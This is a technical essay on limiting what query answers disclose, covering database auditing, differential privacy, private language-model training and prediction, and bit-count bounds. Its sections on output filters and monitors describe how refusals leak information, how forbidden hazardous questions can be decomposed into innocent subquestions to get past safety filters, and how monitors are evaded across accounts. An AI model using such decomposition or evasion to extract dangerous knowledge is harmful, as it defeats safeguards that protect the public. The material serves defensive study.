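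Kenthapadi and colleagues added a probabilistic definition to cover partial disclosure as well. It counts a compromise if the probability that a value lies in some small interval changes too much once the answers are known. Suppose salaries are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, so each person has a 10 percent chance of earning more than 90. If an answer reveals that two people's salaries add up to 150, that chance doubles to 20 percent for both. A total over 1,000 people typically moves each person's chance only to about 9.5 or 10.5 percent.

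To apply this definition without using the true answer, the auditor generates many random sets of records that fit the earlier answers. It computes the new answer for each set and refuses the query if too many of those answers would shift somebody's probabilities too far. An unlikely total, such as everyone earning the maximum, no longer forces a refusal. Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that totals can be audited this way. However, the guarantee depends on the auditor's starting probabilities and doesn't cover a questioner who began with better information.

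### Refusals, users and updates

An auditor that refused every query would be safe, so auditors should also be judged by how often they refuse. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) found that an auditor for sum queries refuses few of them when the database is large. The paper also presents efficient auditors for maximum queries and for mixtures of maximum and minimum queries.

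The finding on totals is encouraging only while the log is short compared with the number of people in the database. With n people, an auditor can release at most n − 1 independent totals without revealing anyone's value. After that, it can answer only queries whose results follow from earlier answers. With 1,000 people and groups that include each person with probability one half, fewer than 3 percent of new queries would qualify. Ordinary users of a national database will never reach this limit, but users of a small company's payroll database might.

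A malicious user can do harm much sooner, by asking a query that forces the auditor to refuse useful ones later. For example, such a user could ask a hospital database with the treatment costs of 1,000 patients for the total over all patients except one. The auditor answers, because this total reveals no individual patient's costs. From then on it must refuse to give anyone the total for all 1,000 patients, since subtracting the first total from the second would reveal the missing patient's costs. The hospital can prevent this by entering its important statistics in the log before it admits any users. The auditor will then refuse the malicious query instead.

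Updates to the data can create new leaks. If a new patient arrives between two queries for the hospital's total, the difference between the answers is that patient's costs. The auditor also has to keep protecting old values after they change, so every update adds an unknown to its equations. An early scheme by Chin prohibited updates because they would have made its time and storage requirements grow without limit, though later researchers found ways around this. An update can also make a refused query safe. If another patient's costs change by an unknown amount, the auditor can release the total for all 1,000 patients, because subtracting the old total now gives the sum of that change and the missing patient's costs.

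Collusion is harder to deal with. If the auditor keeps a separate history for each user, one user can ask for a department's total salary and a colleague can ask for the total without the manager. Each history is safe on its own, but the difference between the two totals is the manager's salary. Keeping one history for all users prevents this, but then everyone shares the same n − 1 answers, and a stranger's queries can use them up. Users can also learn a little about each other, because an unexpected refusal suggests that someone has asked about an overlapping group. That doesn't endanger the records, since the auditor already assumes that all users pool what they know.

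The auditor also has to work while the user waits. Lu, Li and colleagues, in *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure*, say that existing methods take a lot of time and storage, especially when the auditor has to stop users from narrowing a value to a small range. Those methods solved a new linear program over the whole log for every query. Lu and colleagues instead store the current range for each value and adjust it when a new query comes in. A simulatable auditor needs more computation because it has to test many possible answers.

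Some designers have tried to let the auditor keep using the true answer and deal with the leak separately. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* works out everything a refusal reveals and uses it in later decisions, for totals, maximums, minimums and deviations. In Nissim's example with ranges, that record would show that d1 and d2 were both near one end, so the auditor would withhold d2 + d3. Record-keeping alone wouldn't have helped with the five salaries, because the refusal itself was the disclosure. In a case like that, an auditor has to consider what a refusal would reveal before issuing it.

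*Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* deals with databases in which some entries are confidential and others are open. Hiding the confidential entries may not be enough, because rules can connect them to open ones. For example, if pay depends only on grade, one employee's salary reveals the salary of everyone in the same grade. The paper aims for full deniability, which means that users learn nothing about the confidential entries, and rejects protection that only prevents exact reconstruction.

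### Filters that read the draft answer

Providers of language models often refuse queries by the method that fails for databases. The model drafts an answer, and the service withholds it if a filter finds something forbidden in it. This isn't simulatable, because the decision depends on text that the questioner hasn't seen. Suppose an assistant can read personnel files, and a filter blocks any draft that reports disciplinary action. If an outsider asks whether a certain employee has ever faced any, the assistant says no when the file records none and the service refuses otherwise, so the outsider can take a refusal as a yes.

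A model's own refusals can leak information in the same way, since they can depend on anything in the model's context, including documents and instructions the user can't see. Because the service samples answers at random, it may refuse a question once and answer it the next time, so an adversary who repeats the question can learn from how often it refuses. Some services check an answer while sending it and cut it off partway, which shows the adversary roughly where the forbidden text began.

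A filter that reads only the user's messages avoids most of the leakage from refusals, but its rule must not contain a secret. For example, if a company blocks every message that mentions the code name of an unannounced product, anyone who guesses the name can confirm it from the refusal.

A simulatable rule for the personnel files would refuse all questions about discipline, whatever the files contain, so even an honest manager asking about an employee with a clean record would get a refusal. The auditor for maximum queries could be more selective because it had only a few dozen possible answers to check. An open question to a language model has far too many possible answers to check, so in practice the rule has to cover whole subjects or whole documents. Such a rule is hardly different from ordinary access control, which is probably the right choice for private documents.

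### Harmless answers that add up

Access control works less well for knowledge that the model acquired in training, because no file holds the dangerous part. An adversary may be able to divide a forbidden question into innocent ones and combine the answers. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure the result by how much more strongly the adversary believes the correct answer to the forbidden question afterwards:

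leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the adversary gives to the correct answer before and after the exchange. The logarithm alone would be the same for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 as for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by p_after gives about 0.02 for the first and 1.98 for the second (with natural logarithms), which better reflects the danger.

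The test used multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe. A smaller model played the adversary and questioned a larger one, while the filter checked both the queries and the answers. The smaller model used either innocent-looking subquestions or a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. With Mistral-7B as the adversary, average leakage in biology was 0.95 for the subquestions and 0.43 for the jailbreak. Going from a blind guess among four options to certainty would score 1.39. The subquestions also set off the filter less often, in about one in three attacks. They outperformed the jailbreak in all four pairings of adversary and questioned model, although one of the differences was not statistically significant.

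Glukhov and colleagues then asked what a guarantee against such leakage would require. Suppose a safeguard keeps the expected leakage of any single answer to at most c, for every adversary it is meant to cover. They proved that over k answers

expected leakage ≤ k × c + dependence between the answers

The last term covers answers that reveal more together than separately. For example, if one answer gives the total of two salaries and another gives the second salary, neither is enough to work out the first, but together they are. The term can be zero, for instance if the answers are independent of one another once the secret is fixed. There is no obvious way to calculate it for a real model, which is a serious gap because the bound is meant to account for such combinations.

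They also describe a safeguard that meets the limit for single answers. It returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns nothing. The value of t is c divided by the largest expected leakage an unprotected answer could have. A coin toss with fixed odds decides whether to refuse, so refusals carry no information, as with a simulatable auditor.

This safeguard can require withholding almost every answer. Suppose one unprotected answer could leak 1 unit, and the provider wants to keep the total leak from 100 answers below 0.5 units. Even if the dependence term is zero, c must be 0.005, so the service can return only one answer in 200. Honest users who ask about the protected subjects lose the same 199 of every 200 answers. Glukhov and colleagues also proved that, under any safeguard meeting their standard, the closer an honest user's question is to a forbidden one, the less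 the user can learn. This would be hard on people like vaccine researchers.

These bounds apply to averages over everything that might have happened, but an investigator knows which answers the service actually returned. If the one answer in 200 was the one that mattered, the adversary has it regardless of the average. The before-and-after comparison is more useful to an investigator, who can give the logged answers to a stand-in for the adversary and measure how much better it does on the forbidden question. This estimate is poor if the real adversary was more skilled or knew more than the stand-in.

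### Monitoring sequences of queries

More recent safeguards take earlier queries into account instead of judging each one alone. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) reviews several of them, including TurnGate, which looks for the earliest answer in a conversation that would complete a harmful capability. The review finds that such monitors got their good results in settings where they see the whole history over which the adversary collects answers.

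An auditor can't rely on a user's query history if the adversary spreads the queries over several sessions or accounts. *TwinGate* (2026) is a defense for traffic that the provider can't trace to particular users. It connects queries by their content, using contrastive learning, which trains a model to give related items similar numerical representations. In the paper's tests, it did substantially better than both monitors that keep a history and filters that don't.

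Connecting queries by content brings back the problem of collusion, because ten students who each ask one chemistry question can look just like one adversary with ten accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* keeps the visible queries the same and changes only whether the people behind them share their answers. A monitor that sees only the queries must treat both cases alike, so it will either refuse the students or answer the adversary. A database auditor with one shared history treats all users as if they were colluding, so it refuses some honest users.

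These monitors can also reveal information by refusing. If a service answers nine questions but refuses the tenth because the answer would complete something dangerous, the adversary learns that the tenth answer matters and can look for it elsewhere.

### Counting refusals in the log

An investigator who runs an offline test on only the answered queries will miss what the refusals disclosed. In the five-salary example, the log contains a single answer, 10, which determines nobody's salary, and a refusal that determines x5. To work out what the refusal disclosed, the investigator has to find which sets of salaries would have made the auditor refuse and rule out all the others. This requires knowing the exact rule the auditor used at the time. If the auditor was simulatable, the investigator can leave the refusals out.

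With a language model, the investigator can rerun the logged query with different versions of the private document, as with the door codes, and see how often the service refuses. Suppose it refuses 80 percent of the time when the personnel file mentions disciplinary action and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. An adversary who thought the two equally likely would be 89 percent sure of disciplinary action after one refusal. An answer that avoided the subject would instead lower the probability from 50 to 18 percent. These figures are estimates and may be badly off if the provider has changed the filter since the breach.

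The log may also contain drafts that the filter blocked. The adversary never received them, so the investigator should count as disclosed only what the refusal implied about their text. The refused queries are still worth reading, because they show what the adversary was looking for and sometimes how much it already knew.

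## Privacy accounting as a bound set before the breach

A query auditor either releases an exact answer or refuses. A provider using *differential privacy* instead adds random error to every answer, chosen to limit how much anyone can learn about any one record. The provider proves this limit before answering any queries, so an investigator can later use the number of answers to bound what an adversary could have learned about a record. The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for its 2020 tables.

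### A limit on changed odds

A system is differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, give the standard definition:

P[M(x) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) in S] + δ

Here M is the system, x and x′ are any two databases that differ in one record, and S is any set of outputs. The number ε (epsilon) is the *privacy loss*, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, which is zero in the simplest systems.

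Suppose an adversary suspects that a certain person's record is in the database. By Bayes' rule, each output multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probability with the record to its probability without it. That ratio is at most e^ε. At ε = 1, the limit is about 2.72, so a suspicion of 1 percent (odds of 1 to 99) can rise to about 2.7 percent. At ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000, and the same suspicion can rise to 99.6 percent.

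A provider can achieve this for a count by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution. The probability of an answer then falls by a factor of e^ε with each step of 1 away from the true count. One person changes the true count by at most 1, and therefore changes the probability of any answer by at most that factor. At ε = 0.1, the average error is 10. Errors of that size would have hidden the difference of 1 that revealed the patient's diagnosis in the hospital example.

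The limit holds whatever the adversary already knew, so the investigator doesn't have to guess at that knowledge. It also holds under *post-processing*, meaning anything the adversary does later with the answers alone. Someone who buys the transcript in ten years and analyzes it with better methods still can't exceed the limit.

Differential privacy limits only what a person's own record adds to what outsiders can learn. Outsiders can still guess someone's race from their neighbors' race, as in the census dispute.

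### Adding up a hundred answers

*Composition* means working out the total privacy loss from many answers. Suppose an adversary received 100 answers at ε = 0.1 each. In the worst case, every answer shifts the odds in the same direction by the full factor of e^0.1. These factors multiply to e^10, so the total privacy loss is 10.

That worst case is very unlikely. Because of the noise, some answers make the record's presence look more likely and others less, so the odds move back and forth with a slight drift toward the truth. The *advanced composition* theorem makes use of this. For k answers, it gives

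total ε = k × ε × (e^ε − 1) + ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ))

The first term is the drift, which is 1.05 here. The second allows for bad luck and is 5.26 if δ is one in a million. The total is about 6.3, so except with a probability of one in a million, the answers can raise an adversary's suspicion from 1 percent to no more than about 85 percent.

Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, quote a later version of the theorem with a smaller drift term. This version gives 5.8 for the same 100 answers, which lowers the maximum to about 76 percent. An upper bound can therefore tighten after the breach, without new evidence, if someone finds a better proof.

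At ε = 0.1, simple addition gives a lower total than advanced composition for up to about 34 answers, and an investigator can use whichever total is smaller. For 1,000 answers, simple addition gives 100 and advanced composition gives 27, but neither total usefully limits what an adversary who started with a 1 percent suspicion could have learned. Some growth in the total is unavoidable, because Dinur and Nissim's attack recovers nearly every record from enough accurate answers.

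### Adversaries who decide as they go

These theorems allow the adversary to choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. Rogers and colleagues pointed out that the theorems also require fixing the number of answers and the ε of each one in advance, a condition people had generally overlooked. An intruder follows no such schedule and may stop as soon as it has what it wants or continue until someone notices.

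Rogers and colleagues showed that counting the answers after the adversary has gone and putting the count into the formula is valid for simple addition but not for advanced composition. The advanced composition formula allows for bad luck at one stopping point chosen beforehand, but an adversary who watches the odds and stops when they have drifted unusually far has had many chances to reach an unlikely value.

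"Privacy Odometers and Filters" proposed two ways to bound total privacy loss. A *privacy filter* takes a budget and cuts off access before the total can exceed it. A *privacy odometer* gives a running upper bound after every answer, and with probability 1 − δ all of these bounds hold at once. The filter suits a provider planning a service. The odometer is better for an investigator because it gives a bound for whatever point the adversary stopped at.

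The first filters and odometers gave much looser bounds than advanced composition. Whitehouse and colleagues removed most of the gap by tracking V, the sum of the squares of the individual privacy losses. Their filter stops before

√(2V × ln(1/δ)) + V/2

exceeds the budget. A hundred answers at ε = 0.1 give V = 1 and a total of 5.8, the same as if someone had fixed everything in advance. An answer at ε = 0.2 uses as much of V as four answers at 0.1. One of their odometers, suitably tuned, gives about 6.2 at the same point, so not knowing when the adversary would stop costs only about 0.4. Rogers and colleagues proved that an odometer must sometimes pay a price of this kind.

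A filter on each account does not limit an adversary who has several. With five accounts, each allowed a total of 5.8, V can reach 5 and the combined bound is about 14.3. Simple addition would give 29, but 14.3 is still far too high to protect anyone. Putting all accounts under one budget would prevent this, but it would have the same drawback for ordinary users as a shared auditing history.

### Charging each person separately

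Standard accounting assumes that every answer reveals as much as possible about everyone. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) instead tracks each person's privacy loss separately. If a system adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise to a total, the loss recorded for a person is proportional to the square of their contribution. For a payroll total, someone who contributes a tenth of the maximum has a hundredth of the maximum loss, and someone outside the group has none.

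Individual accounting can use much less of a user's privacy budget than standard accounting. Suppose a platform answers 10,000 queries, each counting the users who took part in a different activity, and a typical user took part in 20 of those activities. Standard accounting counts all 10,000 answers against that user's budget, while individual accounting counts only 20. When a user's budget runs out, the system excludes their data from later answers. This preserves the privacy guarantee however many queries arrive, but the answers become inaccurate if many users are excluded.

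Individual privacy accounts could show an investigator whose records an adversary's queries drew on most. But the accounts are themselves sensitive, because if the adversary asked only about people with a certain disease, anyone with a privacy loss above zero has the disease. Feldman and Zrnic also warn that an individual's figure is not a formal guarantee by itself, because it depends on the private value it describes. The provider has to enforce individual budgets while it answers queries, since calculating them afterwards is not enough.

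### From ε to a limit on reconstruction

Defenders usually want to know whether the adversary could have recovered what a record says, rather than whether the record was there at all. The definition gives a limit on this too. Suppose one record contains a four-digit code and all 10,000 possibilities are equally likely. If the system had never used that record, any method of guessing the code would succeed 1 time in 10,000. Including the record makes each output at most e^ε times as likely, so the chance of a correct guess is at most

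e^ε / 10,000

plus δ. At ε = 1 that is about 1 in 3,700. At 6.3 it is about 5.5 percent, and at 10 the formula gives a number above 1, which is no limit at all. But if the secret has a billion equally likely values, even ε = 10 keeps the chance below 1 in 45,000. A large ε can therefore fail to hide whether someone is in the data while still protecting a long random key. For secrets that people tend to choose, such as passwords, the calculation has to start from the adversary's chance of guessing right beforehand, which may be much higher.

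Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, studied an adversary who knows every training record except one and has the model's parameters. Access to the parameters makes this adversary much stronger than someone with only query access. For simple models such as logistic regression, they could calculate the missing record directly. For neural networks, they trained a second network to reconstruct the missing record from the first network's parameters. Both attacks were feasible against ordinary models, and differential privacy stopped them at settings that reduced the models' accuracy only slightly.

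The usual method for training a neural network privately is DP-SGD. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples. DP-SGD limits how much any single example can influence a step (*clipping*) and adds random noise to each step. The provider then adds up the privacy loss over all the steps, as it would over answers.

In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes and Mahloujifar (2023) derived an upper bound on the success of any reconstruction attack on a model trained with DP-SGD, and built an attack whose results matched the bound. They also found that two sets of training settings with the same ε and δ can allow very different reconstruction rates. A provider that keeps only the final ε may therefore be unable to calculate the tighter bound after a breach. The method in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) needs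 the noise level and sampling rate for every training run that used the protected records, including runs whose models the provider never released.

### Why investigators can't calculate a useful ε afterwards

All these bounds depend on randomness that the provider designed and calibrated before answering. If a system always gives exact answers, an answer that is certain with one set of records may be impossible with another. The ratio of the two probabilities is then infinite, and so is ε. Adding noise to the log after a breach doesn't help, because the adversary already has the original answers.

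Language models do choose their tokens at random, which might seem to provide the necessary noise. *DP-MLM* (2024) shows the connection. The softmax formula has the same form as the *exponential mechanism*, a standard way to make a private choice from a list. If changing one record can move each logit by at most Δ, then at temperature T one sampled token has a privacy loss of at most

ε = 2Δ / T

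The 2 appears because a shift of Δ can multiply the chosen token's softmax numerator by e^(Δ/T) and divide the denominator by the same factor, raising the token's probability by a factor of up to e^(2Δ/T).

An ordinary model has no proven limit on Δ, so the formula gives no finite bound. A provider can limit Δ by clipping the logits to a fixed range, but the range has to be wide for the text to make sense. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) reports that an earlier private system needed a range of about −10 to 10. A single document could then move a logit by as much as 20, which at T = 1 gives ε = 40 for each token. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) multiplies the loss for one word by the length of the text. By that rule, a 500-token answer would have a total ε of 20,000.

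Raising the temperature lowers the privacy loss but makes the text worse. To reach ε = 0.1 per token with the same range, T would have to be 400, and the model would sample almost uniformly from its vocabulary.

Common ways of improving the text weaken the privacy guarantee. Many services sample only from the k tokens with the highest logits (top-k sampling). Vinod and colleagues point out that a change in one private document can push a token out of that group. Its probability then drops to zero, and the privacy loss is infinite. At temperature zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so there is no randomness.

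An investigator can still measure the privacy loss of a logged answer by comparing its probability with and without a given document. In the door-code example, the probabilities are 90 percent for the real code and one in a million for another, so the loss is ln(900,000), or about 13.7. But this figure covers only one answer and one pair of possibilities, whereas ε must bound the loss for every answer and every pair.

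### Training a language model privately

A provider can use its entire privacy budget during training. Answers are then post-processing of the trained model, so the limit on disclosure about the training data stays the same however many queries the adversary makes. The limit would hold even if the adversary stole the parameters, and an investigator could apply it without the query transcript.

The main example is VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained with DP-SGD from the start. The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) gives ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10. At ε = 2, an adversary's suspicion of 1 percent can rise to about 7 percent. Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences to reach this level, because the same amount of noise does less damage when spread over more examples.

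The guarantee protects sequences of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, write that the model learned essentially nothing about a fact that appears in only one sequence. This slightly overstates the protection, since ε = 2 allows the odds to change by a factor of up to 7.4. Longer documents get weaker protection because Google split them into several sequences. A 5,000-token contract takes up at least five sequences, so the limit for the whole contract is at least ε = 10.

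Privacy lowered the model's quality considerably. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of the same size, and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The first three rows come from Google's report, and the last comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which scored the factual accuracy of texts the models wrote on AI topics.

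| Test (scores in percent) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy on AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

Sinha and McKenna say VaultGemma performs similarly to non-private models from about five years earlier. Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap, since VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 design and training data. But one would expect differential privacy to cause the steep drop in trivia scores, because many trivia answers appear in only a few places in the training data.

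Google also tested whether VaultGemma would reproduce its training text. It gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Google found no memorized text, even counting near matches. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, reports a similar test on some 15,000 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for the non-private Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts at each passage, VaultGemma's share rose to 9.8 percent.

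These results are consistent with the guarantee. According to Google's report, repeated sequences count as separate units, and the sampling could include the same document up to seven times. Each copy multiplies the permitted change in odds by the same factor, so seven copies allow a total ε of 14, or a factor of about 1.2 million. A passage that many websites have copied could appear far more often than that. To apply the guarantee to a particular text, an investigator therefore has to find out how many copies of it were in the training data.

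Many organizations further train an existing model on their own documents. Using differential privacy only at this stage protects those documents, but not the data used to train the original model. Google's report warns that calling the resulting model private can create a false sense of security, because the original model may already have memorized personal details.

### Paying for every token

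With *private prediction*, the provider trains its models in the ordinary way and adds noise to their outputs. In a common design, the provider splits the private data into, say, 250 parts and trains a separate model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers vote on every query, and the system adds noise to the vote counts and releases the answer with the highest noisy count. Each record is in only one teacher's training data, so it can change only one vote per query, and the noise can hide that change.

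Each released answer uses up some of the privacy budget, and for a language model each token is a separate release. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a drawback compared with private training, which incurs a privacy loss only once. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, measured the effect on PMixED, a system that combines teachers trained on private text with a public model. When PMixED spreads a fixed budget over more tokens, it moves each answer closer to the public model's output. It kept at most 56 percent of the improvement that the private text could provide. After a million tokens, or about 2,000 answers of 500 tokens, it kept 1 to 3 percent.

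The same approach can protect documents in the context. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes the general method. The system puts each private document in its own prompt and runs all the prompts in parallel. It combines their predictions with noise to choose one token, adds that token to every prompt, and repeats the process. InvisibleInk, the system that Vinod and colleagues built, also runs the model with no private document and clips only the differences from that run, since ordinary knowledge of language needs no protection. For a text of n tokens based on B documents, with clipping limit C and temperature T, the cost is

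ρ = n × C² / (2 × B² × T²)

Here ρ is an alternative measure of privacy loss that is easier to add up over many tokens. It converts to ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)). With 16 documents, C = 1 and T = 1, a 500-token text has a ρ of 0.98, or an ε of about 8.3 when δ is one in a million. A second text from the same documents would raise the total ε to about 12.3.

In tests at ε = 10, InvisibleInk wrote imitation hospital discharge summaries of up to 500 tokens, each from a separate batch of real ones. AdaPMixED, a variant of PMixED, could use up its privacy budget in as few as 10 tokens. With 8 to 16 model runs per token, InvisibleInk's summaries scored about 71 to 74 percent on a measure of similarity to real ones. The same model scored 68.6 percent without seeing any private documents, so using them added only about 2 to 5 percentage points.

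The formula also shows why this method doesn't suit an assistant that answers questions about one contract. With B = 1 and the other settings unchanged, ε is about 370. To bring it back to 8.3, C would have to fall to 1/16, and the contract could then barely affect the choice of any token. The method can convey only what many documents have in common. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial way around this. It limits the influence of selected tokens in the context, such as names, so that the system can paraphrase the rest of a document. Someone has to identify the sensitive tokens first, and the guarantee doesn't cover the others.

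Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani suggest a weaker guarantee that reduces quality much less. They create 128 overlapping subsets of the private text, each containing half of the records, and train a model on each. One subset, chosen at random, is the real one, and the system adds noise only where the models disagree about the next token. After a million tokens, an adversary guessing whether a given record was in the real subset will be right at most 51.08 percent of the time. The system retained 74 percent of the benefit of training on the private text.

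This bound depends on the random choice among the selections, whereas differential privacy holds for any database. The bound also doesn't stop private text from appearing in the answers. When the researchers forced models to memorize a test string, the system produced the string about equally often whether or not the real selection's model had memorized it. The adversary couldn't tell whether the string was in the real selection, but could still read it. Even under such a bound, an investigator who finds a customer's details in the transcript has shown that the adversary received them.

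### How much private predictions leak in practice

A bound calculated from ε may be much higher than the real leakage. Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) measured the difference for four systems in *Auditing Private Prediction*. For each system, they compared the answers from two datasets that differed in one record. They then set a lower bound on the privacy loss based on how reliably an attacker could tell the two sets of answers apart. Because a single noisy answer reveals so little, they needed about 100 million trials per query, most of them simulated.

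Leakage depended mainly on who chose the queries. PromptPATE, which uses prompted language models as teachers, leaked nearly the maximum possible when the attacker repeated one well-chosen question. Each teacher saw only one private example, so changing that example could reliably change a vote. PATE, an older design with separately trained teachers, leaked less. It assigned records to teachers at random, and one record rarely changed a teacher's vote. When the attacker could use only ordinary queries, PATE's leakage was negligible, even if the attacker had planted a misleading record in the data.

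Defenders can use a log to tell which kind of attacker they faced. If an adversary asked a PATE system a thousand varied questions and repeated none, it probably learned far less than the formal bound allows. That is an estimate, because a cleverer attack on the same answers might recover more. To defend against repetition, Chadha and colleagues suggest storing each answer and returning it when the question comes up again.

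In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on private examples in a language model's context. They inserted a distinctive test string, or *canary*, in half of the trials, asked a question designed to reveal it, and guessed from the output whether the canary was there. Their formula turns the results into a lower bound on ε. If the test detects the canary in 60 percent of the trials that contain it and wrongly reports it in 10 percent of the others, then ε is at least ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8.

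For the systems with a formal guarantee, the measured leakage rose with the stated ε, as it should. When a defense relied on instructions to the model, or on a second model that checked its answers, the attack could always tell whether the canary was there. But those defenses had little effect on the quality of the answers, while the systems with a formal guarantee did noticeably worse than an unprotected model. Their answers were worse even without noise, because each prompt contained only part of the data.

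### Disclosures that neither method limits

Private training does not protect documents that reach the model after training. VaultGemma's guarantee would still hold if an assistant built on it copied a confidential contract word for word from its context. Private prediction can protect such documents, but only if the provider used it for the answers in question, and it works best when each answer draws on many documents. A provider's standing instructions are hard to protect this way because the same text affects every answer and the model has to follow it closely.

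Facts that many records share are also outside the guarantee. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma will generally be able to provide information that appears in many training sequences. Suppose a company trains a model on its email, and 3,000 messages mention an unannounced merger. Even with a small ε for each message, the model can learn about the merger from all of them together. The company could protect all of each employee's messages as a single unit, but the merger would still appear in other people's email. Only a limit on the company's email as a whole would cover the merger, and a model trained under a strict version of that limit would learn almost nothing from the email.

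The model's abilities are even further from what ε measures. Differential privacy lets a model learn whatever does not depend on any one record, including most of what makes it useful. An adversary can use a million answers from a privately trained model for distillation without adding to the privacy loss for the training data. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani therefore treat the copying of a model as a separate threat. A provider can use the privacy loss computed for someone's queries as a rough sign that they are copying the model, but this does not limit how good the copy will be. A small ε also would not keep a model from writing an exploit for a flaw that it found by itself.

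## The number of bits a transcript can carry

Differential privacy limits disclosure only if the provider added noise before the breach. A cruder limit requires no preparation, because it depends only on how many different answers the adversary could have received. A yes-or-no answer can't convey a whole contract, whatever the question was. In *quantitative information flow*, the study of how many bits of a secret a program's output reveals, the leakage is at most log2 N bits, where N is the number of possible outputs.

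### Why guessing a password needs its own measure

The traditional measure of leakage uses Shannon entropy, the average uncertainty about a secret X:

H(X) = Σ P(x) × log2(1 / P(x))

A random four-digit code has an entropy of log2(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. The leakage is the entropy before the adversary sees the output minus the average entropy afterwards.

But someone attacking a password needs only one correct guess, and the average uncertainty can stay high while that guess becomes easy. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), therefore proposed a measure based on the adversary's chance of guessing right the first time:

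min-entropy leakage = log2(V_after / V_before)

V_before is the probability of the most likely value, and V_after is the average chance that the adversary's first guess is correct after seeing the output. A leakage of 3 bits means that seeing the output makes a correct first guess 8 times as likely, on average.

Smith compares two programs that handle a random secret, such as a 128-bit password. Program A releases the whole password if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise releases the number 1. Program B always releases the last 17 bits. A therefore reveals the entire password one time in eight, while B leaves the adversary with a 1 in 2^111 chance of guessing the rest. The Shannon leakage is about 16.2 bits for A and 17 for B, which ranks B as slightly worse. The min-entropy leakage is about 125 bits for A and 17 for B, which reflects the danger much better.

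The limit of log2 N holds for both measures. For min-entropy leakage the proof is short. An adversary who makes the best guess for every output y is right with probability

V_after = Σ_y max_x P(x) × P(y | x)

No term in this sum can exceed V_before, because P(y | x) is at most 1. There are N terms, so V_after is at most N × V_before. The starting probabilities can be anything, so the limit holds whatever the adversary already knew.

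Some adversaries get several tries or benefit from a near miss. Alvim, Smith and co-authors modeled these cases with a *gain function*, which scores each guess against each possible secret. They proved that, for any gain function, the maximum leakage is no larger than the maximum min-entropy leakage, a result that *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) calls the "miracle" theorem. For example, if a lock allows three tries at a four-digit code, a yes-or-no answer can raise the average chance of opening it from 3 in 10,000 to at most 6 in 10,000.

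Like the bounds of Glukhov and colleagues, this limit applies only to averages. Suppose an adversary asks an assistant whether the door code is 1987. The answer is yes or no, so it leaks at most one bit, and the adversary's chance of guessing the code rises on average from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. But if the answer is yes, the adversary learns the whole code. For a secret that nobody could plausibly guess, such as a long random key or a model's parameters, a lucky guess is so unlikely that the limit holds in practically every case.

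The limit also doesn't depend on how well the adversary used each answer, so it is 14 bits for any 14 yes-or-no answers. Fourteen questions like "Is the code above 5,000?" can identify any four-digit code, because 2^14 is more than 10,000. Fourteen guesses at single codes have only 15 distinguishable results, as Smith points out for password checkers in general, and raise the adversary's chance of naming the code to just 15 in 10,000.

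### Seventeen bits per token

Each token from a model with a vocabulary of 131,072 (2^17) tokens carries at most 17 bits. The number of possible transcripts multiplies with each token, so the limits in bits add, however cleverly the adversary chose the queries. The total therefore has no unknown term for answers that reveal more together than separately, unlike the bound that Glukhov and colleagues derived. The queries don't count, since the adversary wrote them. The marker that ends each answer does count as a token, which accounts for any information in the answer's length.

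An answer of 1,000 tokens carries at most 17,000 bits, or 2,125 bytes. At that length, 16,000 answers carry at most 34 megabytes, and 16 million answers, as many as a large distillation campaign might collect, carry at most 34 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so 16 million answers could hold no more than 3.4 percent of it. Sending the whole model this way would take at least 470 million answers.

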